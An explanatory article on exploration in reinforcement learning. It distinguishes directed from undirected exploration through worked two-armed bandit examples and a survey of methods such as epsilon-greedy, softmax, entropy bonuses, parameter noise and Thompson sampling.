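# Directed and random exploration: how to tell whether an agent's costly actions seek information

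## Why a costly action may or may not be a search for information

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into an action, or into probabilities over the possible actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Because the agent collects its own data, it faces a conflict that doesn't arise when a system learns from ready-made examples. It can take the action that looks best now, which researchers call exploitation, or try one that looks worse but may reveal something that brings more reward later, which they call exploration.

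The simplest setting for this conflict is the bandit task, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent chooses among several machines, each with its own average payout, and learns only what the chosen machine pays on each pull. From these payouts it can form a posterior belief, which is the probability of each possible payout rate given the evidence so far. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) works through a case with three machines that pay out 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. A greedy agent, one that always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward, starts with an expectation of 0.5 for each machine. If it tries the worst machine first and wins twice, it stays there, because its expectation for the other two is still 0.5. Over ten thousand simulated runs, the greedy agent did not always end up at the best machine.

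So some willingness to give up reward is useful. Langford's encyclopedia entry *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* describes exploration actions as suboptimal actions that gather the information an agent needs to act well later. This definition assumes the purpose of the actions, which is awkward when we are trying to find out what that purpose is. In a more neutral usage, exploration means choosing, for any reason, an action other than the one with the highest expected immediate reward. The agent may be trying to learn something, but its choices may also be noisy, follow a habit, or rest on estimates that training got wrong.

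### Two machines

Suppose an agent has N pulls left and can use each one on either of two machines. The known machine pays 0.6 per pull. The unfamiliar one pays either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability, so a single pull reveals which. The number of pulls left, N, is called the horizon. A longer horizon gives the agent more chances to use what it learns.

The unfamiliar machine has a lower expected reward on the next pull, 0.5 against 0.6. Staying with the known machine for all N pulls earns 0.6N. Trying the unfamiliar machine first earns 0.5 on average from that pull. Half of the time it turns out to pay 1, and the agent keeps it for the remaining N − 1 pulls; otherwise the agent goes back to the known machine. Each later pull therefore earns (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 on average, and the whole plan earns 0.5 + 0.8(N − 1).

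With one pull left, trying the unfamiliar machine loses 0.1 in expected reward. With two left, it gains 0.1, and each further pull adds 0.2. The value of information is the expected gain in later reward from choosing with an observation rather than without it. Here it is 0.2(N − 1), where N is the number of pulls left, and the immediate loss from trying the machine is 0.1 for any N.

This works only because the uncertainty about the unfamiliar machine is reducible, or epistemic, meaning that more observation would remove it. A coin machine, by contrast, pays 1 or 0 on a fresh fair coin flip at each pull. Its mean is also 0.5 and its first payout is just as hard to predict, but seeing that payout doesn't help predict the next one. An agent that tries the coin machine once and then returns to the known machine ends up 0.1 behind on average at every horizon.

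| Pulls left (N) | Stay with the known machine | Try the unfamiliar machine first | Try the coin machine once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 5.9 |

Suppose a different agent faces the same choice but picks its first machine by tossing a coin. Half of the time it pulls the unfamiliar machine, giving up the same 0.1 and seeing the same payout as an agent that made the calculation above. An observer who sees one such first pull with N = 10 learns little. The calculating agent always makes this pull and the coin-tosser makes it half of the time, so the observation favours the calculating agent by only two to one. If the unfamiliar machine is on the right, the observation doesn't favour the calculating agent at all over one that always begins with the right-hand machine. It also doesn't reveal whether the agent's training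 left it expecting 0.7 from every unfamiliar machine. Such an agent's pull is costly according to the evidence but not by its own estimate, and the agent would make the same mistake with the coin machine.

### Directed and undirected exploration

*Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun, 1992) gave these possibilities their names by dividing exploration techniques into directed and undirected ones. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) separates the two by whether a technique uses knowledge specific to exploration. Undirected techniques use none and generally rely on chance, as in a random walk or a rule that picks a random action with some fixed probability. Thrun also counts rules that choose high-value actions more often than low-value ones as undirected, because an estimate of reward is not a record of what the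 agent still has to learn. Directed techniques keep such a record and use it to choose actions, for instance ones that lead to situations the agent has seldom visited.

Thrun's reason for the division was efficiency. Langford gives the example of a chain of states where one action leads a step forward, the other leads back to the start, and the only reward is at the far end. With twenty steps, an agent that picks at random gets through on about one attempt in a million, and each added step halves its chances. Thrun and Moller, in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, add that random exploration wastes time in regions the agent already knows and repeats harmful mistakes, so a child exploring this way would burn itself again and again.

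Thrun and Moller tested directed exploration on a simulated robot that had to get round an obstacle to a goal by either of two equally good paths. The system learned a model of the room and trained a second network, the "competence map", to predict how wrong that model would be in each place. It then sent the robot where the predicted error was high, but turned exploration off when a collision looked likely. With random exploration, the robot crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs and found neither path. With pure exploitation, after a little randomness at the start, it crashed in about 11,000 of 15,000 runs and found one path. With directed exploration, it crashed in about 4,000 of 15,000 and found both. The test covered only one toy room, and Thrun and Moller note that their method directs the robot to explore more or less everything, relevant or not. Still, the robot's detours depended on what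 its model had not yet learned.

Thrun's division between directed and undirected exploration needs two adjustments to be usable for trained agents. First, undirected exploration should include fixed habits as well as the mostly random techniques Thrun described, because either kind would be the same whether or not there was anything to learn. Directed exploration depends on what the agent does not know and favours the options that would reduce that uncertainty, though the exact criterion takes more care. Second, Thrun was sorting algorithms that people had written, so anyone could classify one by reading it, but a trained agent's exploration rule is somewhere in the network's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, and an observer has to infer it.

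### Agents that learn with fixed weights

The agents that raise this question most sharply come from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with memory on many related tasks so that it learns within a new task without changing its weights. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe two loops. The outer loop is ordinary slow training: it draws a task from some distribution, lets the agent work on it for a while, and adjusts the weights so that the agent collects more reward. The inner loop is what goes on within that stretch of work, as the agent adapts to the particular task it has landed in. (Some methods in the survey also change part of the policy's parameters in the inner loop. The memory-based methods don't.)

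A standard example is RL², in which the agent is a recurrent network. At each step it uses the current state, its last action and its last reward to update a hidden state, which persists for as long as the agent works on one task. Training maximises the total reward over that period. If the tasks were two-machine problems with ten pulls each, training would therefore credit an early pull of the unfamiliar machine with the later reward it made possible, 7.7 against 6.0 on average, and could strengthen the habit of making that pull when the horizon is long enough. Beck and colleagues point out that the history of actions and rewards is enough to compute the posterior belief, so such a network can in principle learn the policy with the best expected total reward under uncertainty. That policy explores more when the horizon is longer, and doesn't explore to reduce uncertainty unless doing so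 would raise later reward. They add that in practice these networks may have difficulty learning this policy when good exploration takes many steps and is very different from exploitation.

Language models that adapt to a task through the text in their context fit the same description. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on their history, without parameter updates. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) defines the approach by how the agent adapts at test time, which is through changes in its context alone while its weights stay fixed.

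"Exploration" can therefore refer to two processes. During training, a designer makes the agent try things through random actions, entropy bonuses (extra reward for keeping choices varied) or novelty bonuses. Beck and colleagues call this meta-exploration, because it searches among ways of exploring. The trained agent then explores within a new task. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that opens every cabinet on entering an unfamiliar kitchen. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) separated the two processes by collecting all their training data with uniformly random actions, then testing a trained agent whose objective contained no exploration bonus.

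This section is only about the trained agent's exploration. Designers can also make an agent act randomly during training, and this can affect how it behaves afterwards. Beck and colleagues observe that many training bonuses encourage behaviour that should not occur at test time, and that designers can fade them out for this reason. If the bonuses are not fully removed, the trained agent may keep making costly choices that have nothing to do with what it could learn.

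### Why total reward cannot settle it

Training on reward alone, with no bonus for curiosity, may give agents a general tendency to gather information. Rentschler and Roberts argue for something close to this. They propose that information-seeking emerges from a purely greedy objective when tasks recur and the agent can remember them; they had expected long-term credit for reward to be necessary too. An agent's costly choices support the general claim only if they are directed exploration. If they are residual noise, they show only that training was unfinished. Even directed exploration on the training tasks would not establish a general tendency, since memory-based agents, according to Beck and colleagues, often generalise poorly beyond the tasks they trained on.

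Rentschler and Roberts define exploration by its aim, the acquisition of information, but they hold that it "is best measured by the total average reward over the whole episode". They reason that agents that explore find better strategies and so earn more. In the two-machine example, however, an agent can earn more without seeking information. With ten pulls, an agent that tosses a coin to choose its first machine and then follows the evidence averages 6.85, while an agent that never explores averages 6.0. When the unfamiliar machine is on the right, the agent with the right-hand habit averages 7.7, the same as the agent that weighs the value of information. A single run can also make the better choice look worse, because half of the time the unfamiliar machine pays nothing and the agent that chose to try it finishes with 5.4, less than the 6.0 earned by never exploring.

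An agent can score well without deliberately exploring. Researchers usually score bandit agents by regret, the gap between an agent's total reward and what it would have earned by always playing the best machine. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) compares a greedy rule with UCB, a directed rule that adds a bonus for machines with few pulls. It finds that the greedy rule has lower regret over a range of problem sizes, but UCB has lower regret when the horizon is long. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) attributes similar results to "free exploration". A greedy agent abandons a machine once its average reward drops below another's, so when there are many machines it samples widely, even though it chooses each pull only for the immediate reward.

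The drops in score that Rentschler and Roberts report should occur whether or not their agent was seeking information. The agent, a language model fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action, played a three-machine bandit. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, it scored 0.704 when the payout rates stayed the same for 30 episodes on average. Its score fell to 0.043 when the rates lasted only one episode on average, and to −0.052 when it had a very short memory. Rentschler and Roberts interpret these drops as exploration disappearing, but an agent that finds a good machine by accident also needs a memory and some remaining pulls to profit from it.

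One of their results is a reason for caution. They retrained the bandit agent with no weight on reward from later episodes, so that training no longer rewarded a pull for the information it gave, and the score barely changed. They attribute this to the network's value estimates, which vary with the details of its context in a way that resembles Thompson sampling, a rule that draws a plausible payout rate for each machine from the posterior belief and picks the highest draw. They acknowledge that this mechanism has no theoretical proof. In a gridworld where the agent had to find its way to a goal, the same change lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408. That is better evidence for information-seeking than the bandit totals, because each episode starts afresh and only the agent's history carries over. But a difference between two averages does not show which of the agent's actions changed, or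 whether those actions were directed at anything the agent did not know.

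## Where undirected exploration comes from

Several ordinary features of training lead an agent to give up reward regardless of what it could learn, and each produces its own pattern of choices. In the two-machine example, most of these patterns can be described by how often the agent pulls the unfamiliar machine and whether that rate changes when the coin machine replaces it.

### Noise in each choice

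The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. At each step the agent picks an action at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The random pick can also land on the best-looking action, so with ε = 0.1 and two machines the agent pulls the worse-looking one 5% of the time. The rule depends only on which estimate is higher. The unfamiliar machine and the coin machine both look worse than the known one, so the rate is 5% for either, whether the agent has one pull left or ten. Over ten pulls, the agent still has a 40% chance of trying the unfamiliar machine at least once.

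Softmax choice, also called Boltzmann exploration, gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated value:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

Here Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, the sum runs over all actions b, and the temperature τ sets the amount of noise. With two machines, the agent picks the one with the lower estimate with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap/τ)), where the gap is the difference between the two estimates. If Q is the expected immediate reward, the gap is 0.1, so a temperature of 0.1 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. The formula doesn't depend on how sure the agent is of its estimates, so the probability for the coin machine is also 27%.

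The size of the gap affects softmax choice but not epsilon-greedy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also compares them on a small task with two actions, and notes that Boltzmann probabilities can change much more smoothly as the reward estimates change. In the two-machine example, the chances of pulling the worse-looking machine are as follows.

| Situation | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | Softmax (τ = 0.1) |
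|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar machine, not yet tried | 5% | 27% |
| Coin machine | 5% | 27% |
| Unfamiliar machine, not yet tried, when the known machine pays 0.7 | 5% | 12% |
| Unfamiliar machine, after it has paid 0 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Known machine, after the unfamiliar one has paid 1 | 5% | 2% |

In the last two rows, the agent has nothing left to learn, yet it keeps choosing the worse machine under both rules. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) criticises Boltzmann exploration for this and for the opposite failing. When the estimates for two actions are close, Boltzmann exploration gives the actions almost equal probability, even if one estimate is far less certain and that action needs more trials. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) also identifies this failure to account for uncertainty as the rule's crucial shortcoming. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) classes both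 rules as undirected, as Thrun did.

That conclusion depends on which values go into the formula. Suppose the agent applies softmax to the total reward it expects over all ten pulls, assuming perfect play after the first. Trying the unfamiliar machine now is worth 7.7, and waiting one pull to try it is worth 7.5. At the same temperature, the agent tries it 88% of the time. For the coin machine, the totals are 5.9 and 6.0, and the rate falls back to 27%. The noise is the same in both cases, but the long-run values include the value of information, so an agent's exploration can be both noisy and directed.

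Value-Difference Based Exploration, which Amin and colleagues describe as an extension of epsilon-greedy, is harder to classify. The agent sets ε separately for each situation and raises it when its value estimates there have been changing a lot, since large errors are assumed to signal uncertainty. It still picks uniformly among the exploratory actions. An agent that keeps revising its estimate after every coin flip will keep ε high around a coin machine, where there is nothing to learn, but the unfamiliar machine's payouts soon stop surprising it, so it will explore less there.

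### Entropy bonuses

Many agents have no separate rule for adding noise. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017) describes one such algorithm, A3C, which always draws its action from the current policy. Designers often add an entropy bonus to its training objective to stop the policy from becoming deterministic. The entropy of a policy π is H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally likely. Without this bonus, Amin and colleagues explain, policy-gradient training, which adjusts action probabilities directly, tends to eliminate variability and may settle on a poor strategy too soon.

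In a one-step choice, this bonus leads exactly to the softmax rule. The agent maximises its expected reward plus τ times its entropy:

Σ π(a) r(a) + τ H(π)

where r(a) is the expected reward of action a. Write π\* for the softmax policy, π\*(a) = exp(r(a)/τ)/Z, with Z the sum of exp(r(b)/τ) over all actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from π\* to π is a measure of how far the two policies differ, never negative and zero only when they are the same:

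D(π, π\*) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π\*(a)] = −H(π) − (1/τ) Σ π(a) r(a) + log Z

Multiplying by τ and rearranging gives

Σ π(a) r(a) + τ H(π) = τ log Z − τ D(π, π\*)

The term τ log Z doesn't depend on π, so the left side is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π\*. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) gives this argument in a slightly more general form.

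With one pull left and τ = 0.1, the best policy under this objective pulls the unfamiliar machine 27% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.573, which is 0.027 less than the known machine's, but the entropy bonus adds 0.058. The total of 0.631 is higher than the 0.6 an agent gets by always pulling the known machine. So an agent that gives up reward by pulling the unfamiliar machine may have learned its objective perfectly, because the objective also rewards variety.

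More training at the same temperature won't remove them either. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) notes that the optimal policy stays stochastic at any temperature above zero. This is because the gradient of the entropy diverges at the edge of the range of possible policies, where some action has probability zero, as *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) states. Raising that action's probability slightly above zero therefore adds more entropy bonus, per unit of probability, than any finite loss of reward could cancel.

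The reward lost to undirected exploration is also easy to miss in a score. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) bounds the reward a softmax policy gives up by finding the gap between actions that maximizes the loss. For two actions, the loss peaks at about 0.28τ. With a smaller gap, each mistake loses less reward, and with a larger one, the agent makes fewer mistakes. At τ = 0.1, the worst case is 0.028 a pull, and the loss in the two-machine example is almost exactly that.

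Two variations produce behaviour that looks much less like noise. In one, Schulman and colleagues penalise divergence from a reference policy; the ordinary entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference is uniform. The optimal policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r(a)/τ) and normalises the results. If the reference picks the right-hand machine nine times in ten, and the unfamiliar machine is on the right, the trained agent pulls it about 77% of the time with one pull left, because it keeps most of the reference's preference for the right.

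The other variation counts entropy at future steps as well as the present one. Amin and colleagues report that such methods encourage policies that reach high-entropy states. For example, suppose an agent with τ = 0.1 can enter a room with one machine or a room with ten, and then gets one pull. The agent knows that every machine pays 0.6. By the formula τ log Z, the first room is worth 0.6 and the second 0.6 + 0.1 × log 10, or 0.83, so the agent would give up to 0.23 in reward to enter the room with ten machines. It already knows what every machine there pays, though an onlooker might well call its choice curiosity.

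### What annealing and greedy testing remove

Designers often anneal the bonus, meaning that they shrink it as training goes on. At τ = 0 only reward counts, and an ideal agent with one pull left never chooses the unfamiliar machine. But a policy trained with the bonus stays noisy until further training reduces the noise, and that training has a weaker effect as the noise shrinks. If p is the probability of choosing the worse machine, the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.1p. A typical network adjusts the log-odds of the choice, and the slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds has size 0.1p(1 − p), which is about 0.02 when p is 27% and 0.001 when p is 1%. A policy can therefore stay noisy if training ends soon after the bonus does, particularly in situations that rarely came up.

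Some schedules deliberately stop above zero. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) used a standard Atari game agent as a baseline, with ε falling from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first million steps. They scored these agents with the exploration noise still on because they wanted to study exploratory behaviour. On a toy problem in the same paper, they switched all noise off before each evaluation. Two agents from the same paper can therefore differ in how much of their visible behaviour comes from noise the experimenters left on.

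Acting greedily at test, which means always taking the policy's most probable action, removes the sampling noise. The softmax agent's 27% drops to zero. Any behavior the weights determine remains, including the inherited right-hand habit and the preference for rooms with many machines. Greedy testing can also make a slight preference look consistent. An agent that chose the unfamiliar machine 51% of the time, only because its training was unfinished, now chooses it every time.

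Greedy testing can also hide directed exploration. Suppose that, with ten pulls left, an agent pulls the unfamiliar machine 40% of the time and the coin machine only 5% of the time. Its choices plainly depend on what it could learn, but greedy testing sets both rates to zero, which removes the evidence. The same can happen to an agent that explores by Thompson sampling.

### Noise that lasts

*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a well-known weakness of adding noise to single actions: the agent decides afresh at every step, so it may switch back and forth between exploring and exploiting without ever following an exploratory decision through. In the paper's experiments on a chain of states much like Langford's, an epsilon-greedy agent did not learn at all, even on the shortest chain. Designers have addressed this by making the noise persist across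 steps.

Undirected exploration can come from noise in the network's parameters. Plappert and colleagues add a random perturbation to all the weights at the start of an episode and keep it until the end. Within the episode, the agent does the same thing whenever it meets the same situation, which it would almost never do with continuous noise added to its actions. In the next episode, it may consistently do something else.

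Suppose the perturbation shifts the agent's comparison of the two machines by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The worse-looking machine comes out ahead in 16% of episodes. If that machine is the coin machine, and the agent knows it is, the agent pulls it ten times in a row in those episodes and never in the others. If the noise were redrawn at each step, with the same 16% rate, ten pulls in a row would occur about once in a hundred million episodes. So an observer who sees only one episode could easily mistake lasting noise for a settled decision. Over many episodes, the agent pulls the machine an average of 16% of the time under either scheme.

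Lasting noise can also be very effective. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the other kinds of noise that Plappert and colleagues tried left the agent stuck with a strategy of flipping onto its back and wriggling forward, while parameter noise got it past that. On a chain with a tiny reward near the start and a large one at the far end, parameter noise beat epsilon-greedy, which failed completely once the chain was moderately long. But Plappert and colleagues add an important qualification, which is that the best strategy on this chain is always to go right. A perturbation that happens to bias the agent rightwards for a whole episode will find the big reward, and the agent needs no idea of what it has yet to see. (The chain in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* closes this loophole by choosing the correct action at random for each state.)

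Fortunato and colleagues' method, NoisyNet, learns how much noise to use. Each noisy weight has a mean and a noise scale, and gradient descent adjusts both. They tracked the average noise scale in a game-playing agent on five Atari games. It fell in the last layer in every game but rose in the second-to-last layer in three of the five, even though they argue that some noise-free setting always minimises the training loss. Each curve averages only three training runs, and a larger noise scale inside the network need not make the actions more variable, since later layers can damp it. Still, they observed directly that noise can persist in a trained network when the objective contains no bonus for it.

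NoisyNet's variability also differs from one situation to another, but Fortunato and colleagues don't claim that it follows the agent's uncertainty. They distinguish their method from Thompson sampling on the grounds that the distribution over weights need not converge to anything like a posterior belief. An agent whose choices vary more in some places than in others may just have noisier weights there.

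Noise added to actions can also persist across steps. Amin and colleagues describe a variant of epsilon-greedy that repeats its random action for a random number of steps, and a robot controller that sums the random disturbances of recent steps so that each movement resembles the one before. Independent noise had made the robot's movements jerky and damaged it, so the controller's steady, deliberate-looking motion was meant to protect the joints.

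Noise looks most purposeful when an agent has learned it from other tasks. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies*, Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues (2018) gave a policy an extra random input, drawn at the start of each episode and kept fixed throughout. They trained it on 100 related tasks at a time, such as walking a simulated four-legged robot to a goal whose position it had to discover. Training rewarded performance after one round of adaptation to the task, so the policy learned to turn different random inputs into different useful behaviours. On a new task, the robot walked somewhere different in each episode. When the experimenters used the same random input in every episode, the robot explored a much smaller area, though its movements were still partly random.

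Gupta and colleagues call these exploration strategies directed, which is reasonable in that the behaviour reflects where goals lay in earlier tasks. In the stricter sense used here they are undirected, because the robot still draws its destination from a fixed distribution. During adaptation, the robot earns a reward only close to the goal. If every attempt in a round fails, the rewards are all zero and the update rule changes nothing, so until its first success the robot remains as likely as before to go to a corner it has already found empty.

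### Errors and routines

The remaining sources involve no randomness. An underfitted agent is one that training has not properly fitted to its task, and its mistakes can be repeatable. For example, an agent might credit each payout to the wrong machine. It tries the unfamiliar machine, receives 0, lowers its estimate of the known machine instead, and keeps pulling the unfamiliar one, which pays nothing. It does the same when run again. Gupta and colleagues explain that such faults last in recurrent agents because, if a pass through the fixed network produces bad behaviour, "there is no further mechanism for improvement".

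Other agents learn a shortcut. If trying the unfamiliar machine first was always the right move in training, because every horizon was long and there was no coin machine, the agent may learn only to start with whatever is new. It will pull the unfamiliar machine first every time, whether it has ten pulls left or one, and it will do the same with the coin machine. On the original training tasks, it would be indistinguishable from an agent that weighs the value of information.

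Forgetting is a less clear-cut fault. Suppose an agent remembers only its last three pulls and tries any machine of which it has no record. It will pull an unfamiliar machine on its first, fifth and ninth pulls, even if the machine pays 0 each time. The later tries are wasteful given everything the agent has seen, but they are sensible attempts to find out what the machine pays given what it still remembers. They count as directed exploration if "what the agent does not know" means what its memory leaves open, but not if it means what all the evidence it has seen leaves open.

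A fixed sweep, which tries every option once, looks methodical and often works when there is something to learn. With one known machine and ten unfamiliar ones, each equally likely to pay always 1 or always 0, a sweep will almost certainly find a good machine. If the ten are coin machines instead, the agent still tries them all, losing 0.1 on each and 1.0 in total, and gains nothing. The stopping point also distinguishes a sweep from a search for information. In the first case, an agent seeking information would stop at the first machine that paid 1, after about two tries on average, because no other machine could be better, while a sweeping agent would try all ten.

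Sweeps can also recur. Amin and colleagues describe a deterministic version of epsilon-greedy that adds a growing bonus to the estimated value of any action the agent hasn't taken recently, and resets the bonus when the agent takes that action. Suppose the bonus grows by 0.02 a step. After six steps without a pull, the coin machine's boosted value passes 0.6, so the agent pulls it on the seventh step and the bonus resets. In the actual method, the bonuses shrink over time, so the pulls become rarer. Such an agent keeps a record of its own past choices, which would count as directed exploration under Thrun's original division. But the agent can't tell from how long ago it pulled a machine whether it could learn anything from another pull.

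Undirected exploration isn't always random, though Amin and colleagues' classification mixes up the two. They define blind exploration as exploration by random action selection alone, but include a search method in which a robot follows an expanding spiral. The method counts as blind because the robot follows the spiral regardless of what it has learned, but the path isn't random. If an agent's costly choices are orderly and repeatable, that is therefore evidence against action noise. It doesn't establish that the agent is seeking information, because a spiral, a habit or a misread history would also produce orderly choices.

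## What makes exploration directed

Noise, habits and faulty learning can produce almost any short run of choices, so a definition of directed exploration has to cover what the agent would have done in other circumstances. An agent's costly action counts as directed exploration if it meets three conditions:

1. With the expected immediate reward unchanged, the agent would take the action less often, or never, if it already had the answer or had no way of getting it.
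2. When the unknown moves to another option, the agent's exploration moves with it.
3. The agent's later choices use the answer.

For the first condition, a machine that the agent knows will pay exactly 0.5 on every pull is a fairer comparison than the unfamiliar machine after the agent has learned that it pays 1. Learning this gives the agent the answer, but it also raises the machine's expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so a greedy agent would switch to it too. The coin machine covers the case where the agent can't get an answer. All three machines have an expected reward of 0.5 on the next pull, so immediate reward can't explain why an agent pulls the unfamiliar one and leaves the other two alone. Epsilon-greedy, softmax on immediate reward, and an agent with a right-hand habit all pull the three machines at the same rate. The condition uses the words "less often" because a directed agent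 may also be noisy and pull the coin machine now and then.

An agent's exploration can depend on there being something to learn without being directed at it. Suppose an agent picks at random whenever any available machine is unfamiliar, and otherwise picks the machine that looks best. When the known machine is paired with one other, the agent pulls the other half of the time if it is the unfamiliar machine and never if it is the coin machine, so it meets the first condition. But when offered all three, it pulls each a third of the time, even if the unfamiliar machine and the coin machine swap places, so it doesn't favor the machine it could learn from.

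The last condition excludes an agent that always tries a machine whose payout rate it doesn't know, then returns to the known machine whatever it saw. It ignores the coin machine and chooses the unfamiliar one whichever side it is on. But even when the unfamiliar machine pays 1, the agent returns to the one that pays 0.6. Over ten pulls it averages 5.9, which is less than it would earn by never exploring. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* uses the same idea to explain a task that gives people either one choice or six, since they can benefit from what they learn only when they have six.

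Information counts here only if a later choice uses it, because the question is whether the agent gained anything from the reward it gave up. This condition is the easiest to dispute. An agent might give up 0.1 of reward to read a machine's serial number, which has no bearing on any payout, and it would be natural to call that a search for information. A study of curiosity could reasonably drop the condition. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load* makes a similar distinction. It defines prudent exploration relative to a particular thing the agent wants to learn, warns that a decision may reveal nothing relevant to it, and has the agent exploit once no relevant information is left.

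### Three agents that respond to uncertainty

One way to aim exploration is to give uncertain options extra credit. Gershman and Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, describe a version in which the agent scores each option as

score = posterior mean + θ × posterior standard deviation

The posterior standard deviation measures how spread out the agent's belief about the average payout is, and θ sets the size of the bonus. The unfamiliar machine's average is either 1 or 0, each 0.5 away from the mean, so its standard deviation is 0.5. With θ = 1, it scores 1.0 and the known machine scores 0.6, so the agent always tries the unfamiliar one. One pull removes the uncertainty, the unfamiliar machine's score becomes 1 or 0, and the agent chooses correctly from then on. The coin machine's average is certain to be 0.5, so it gets no bonus and the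 agent never pulls it.

The score is still 1.0 on the last pull, so the agent gives up 0.1 for information it can no longer use. Its behaviour also depends heavily on θ. It behaves as just described if θ is above 0.2, but if θ is any lower it never tries the unfamiliar machine, even with a thousand pulls left.

A Thompson sampler instead picks the machine with the highest draw from its belief. The draw for the unfamiliar machine is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so the agent tries it 50% of the time, even on the last pull. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* explains that the agent draws a plausible success rate, though a common misconception is that it draws a plausible outcome. It draws 0.5 for the coin machine every time, so it never pulls it. If it drew outcomes, it would pull the coin machine half of the time for as long as the task lasted.

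A planner compares totals. Amin and colleagues describe the exact version, Bayes-adaptive planning, in which the agent's belief is part of its situation, so that each action leads to a reward and also to a new belief. Write V(N) for the best expected total with N pulls left and the unfamiliar machine untried. Then V(0) = 0 and

V(N) = max{0.6 + V(N − 1), 0.5 + 0.8(N − 1)}

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of trying the machine now. The second is larger whenever two or more pulls remain, so the planner tries the machine then, but never on the last pull.

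| Situation | Uncertainty bonus (θ = 1) | Thompson sampling | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar machine, two or more pulls left | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar machine, last pull | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar machine, after it has paid 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin machine | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Machine that always pays 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Over ten pulls, the bonus agent and the planner both average 7.7. The Thompson sampler averages 7.5, because it sometimes waits a few pulls before trying the unfamiliar machine. On a single pull the planner earns 0.6, the Thompson sampler 0.55 and the bonus agent 0.5.

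All three agents meet the conditions for directed exploration, as long as the requirement to use the answer applies to an agent's overall rule for choosing. If it applied to each pull separately, it would exclude every exploratory last pull, because no later choice could use the answer. The bonus agent's last pull is a mistake, but it comes from the same rule that directed its earlier pulls at the unknown.

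An agent can even use a quantity called the value of information and still ignore the horizon. Amin and colleagues describe Bayesian Q-learning, a method from 1998 that adds to each action's expected value the average gain from learning its true value. For the unfamiliar machine, there is a half chance of discovering a machine that beats the known one by 0.4, so the gain is 0.2. If the values in the formula are payouts per pull, the machine scores 0.7 at every horizon, and the agent tries it on the last pull too. The planner counts that 0.2 once for each later pull, which comes to nothing when no pulls are left. (Bayesian Q-learning itself uses long-run values, so this applies only to a simplified version of it.)

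### Thompson sampling as a hard case

Thompson sampling is hard to classify because it chooses randomly, but its randomness depends on reducible uncertainty. Amin and colleagues list it under directed methods. Gershman and Tzovaras list it under random strategies, but they use "random exploration" only for randomness that rises with total uncertainty, not for ordinary softmax noise. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* calls it a more refined account of random exploration and contrasts it with goal-directed information-seeking. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* instead calls it uncertainty-driven. The definitions in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* would allow both labels, since they equate random exploration with variability in choice and directed exploration with accounting for the uncertainty of each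 estimate.

The disagreement is partly about which property defines the category. Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, say that a directed strategy can favour an option that currently looks worse, while a random strategy always favours the one that looks better. With two options and bell-shaped (Gaussian) beliefs, Thompson sampling is random by this standard. It chooses option 1 with probability

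P(option 1) = Φ((Q₁ − Q₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here Q is the estimated average of an option, σ is the uncertainty about that average, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the belief about the unfamiliar machine were Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as before, the agent would try it Φ(−0.2), or 42%, of the time. More uncertainty would bring the rate closer to 50% but never past it.

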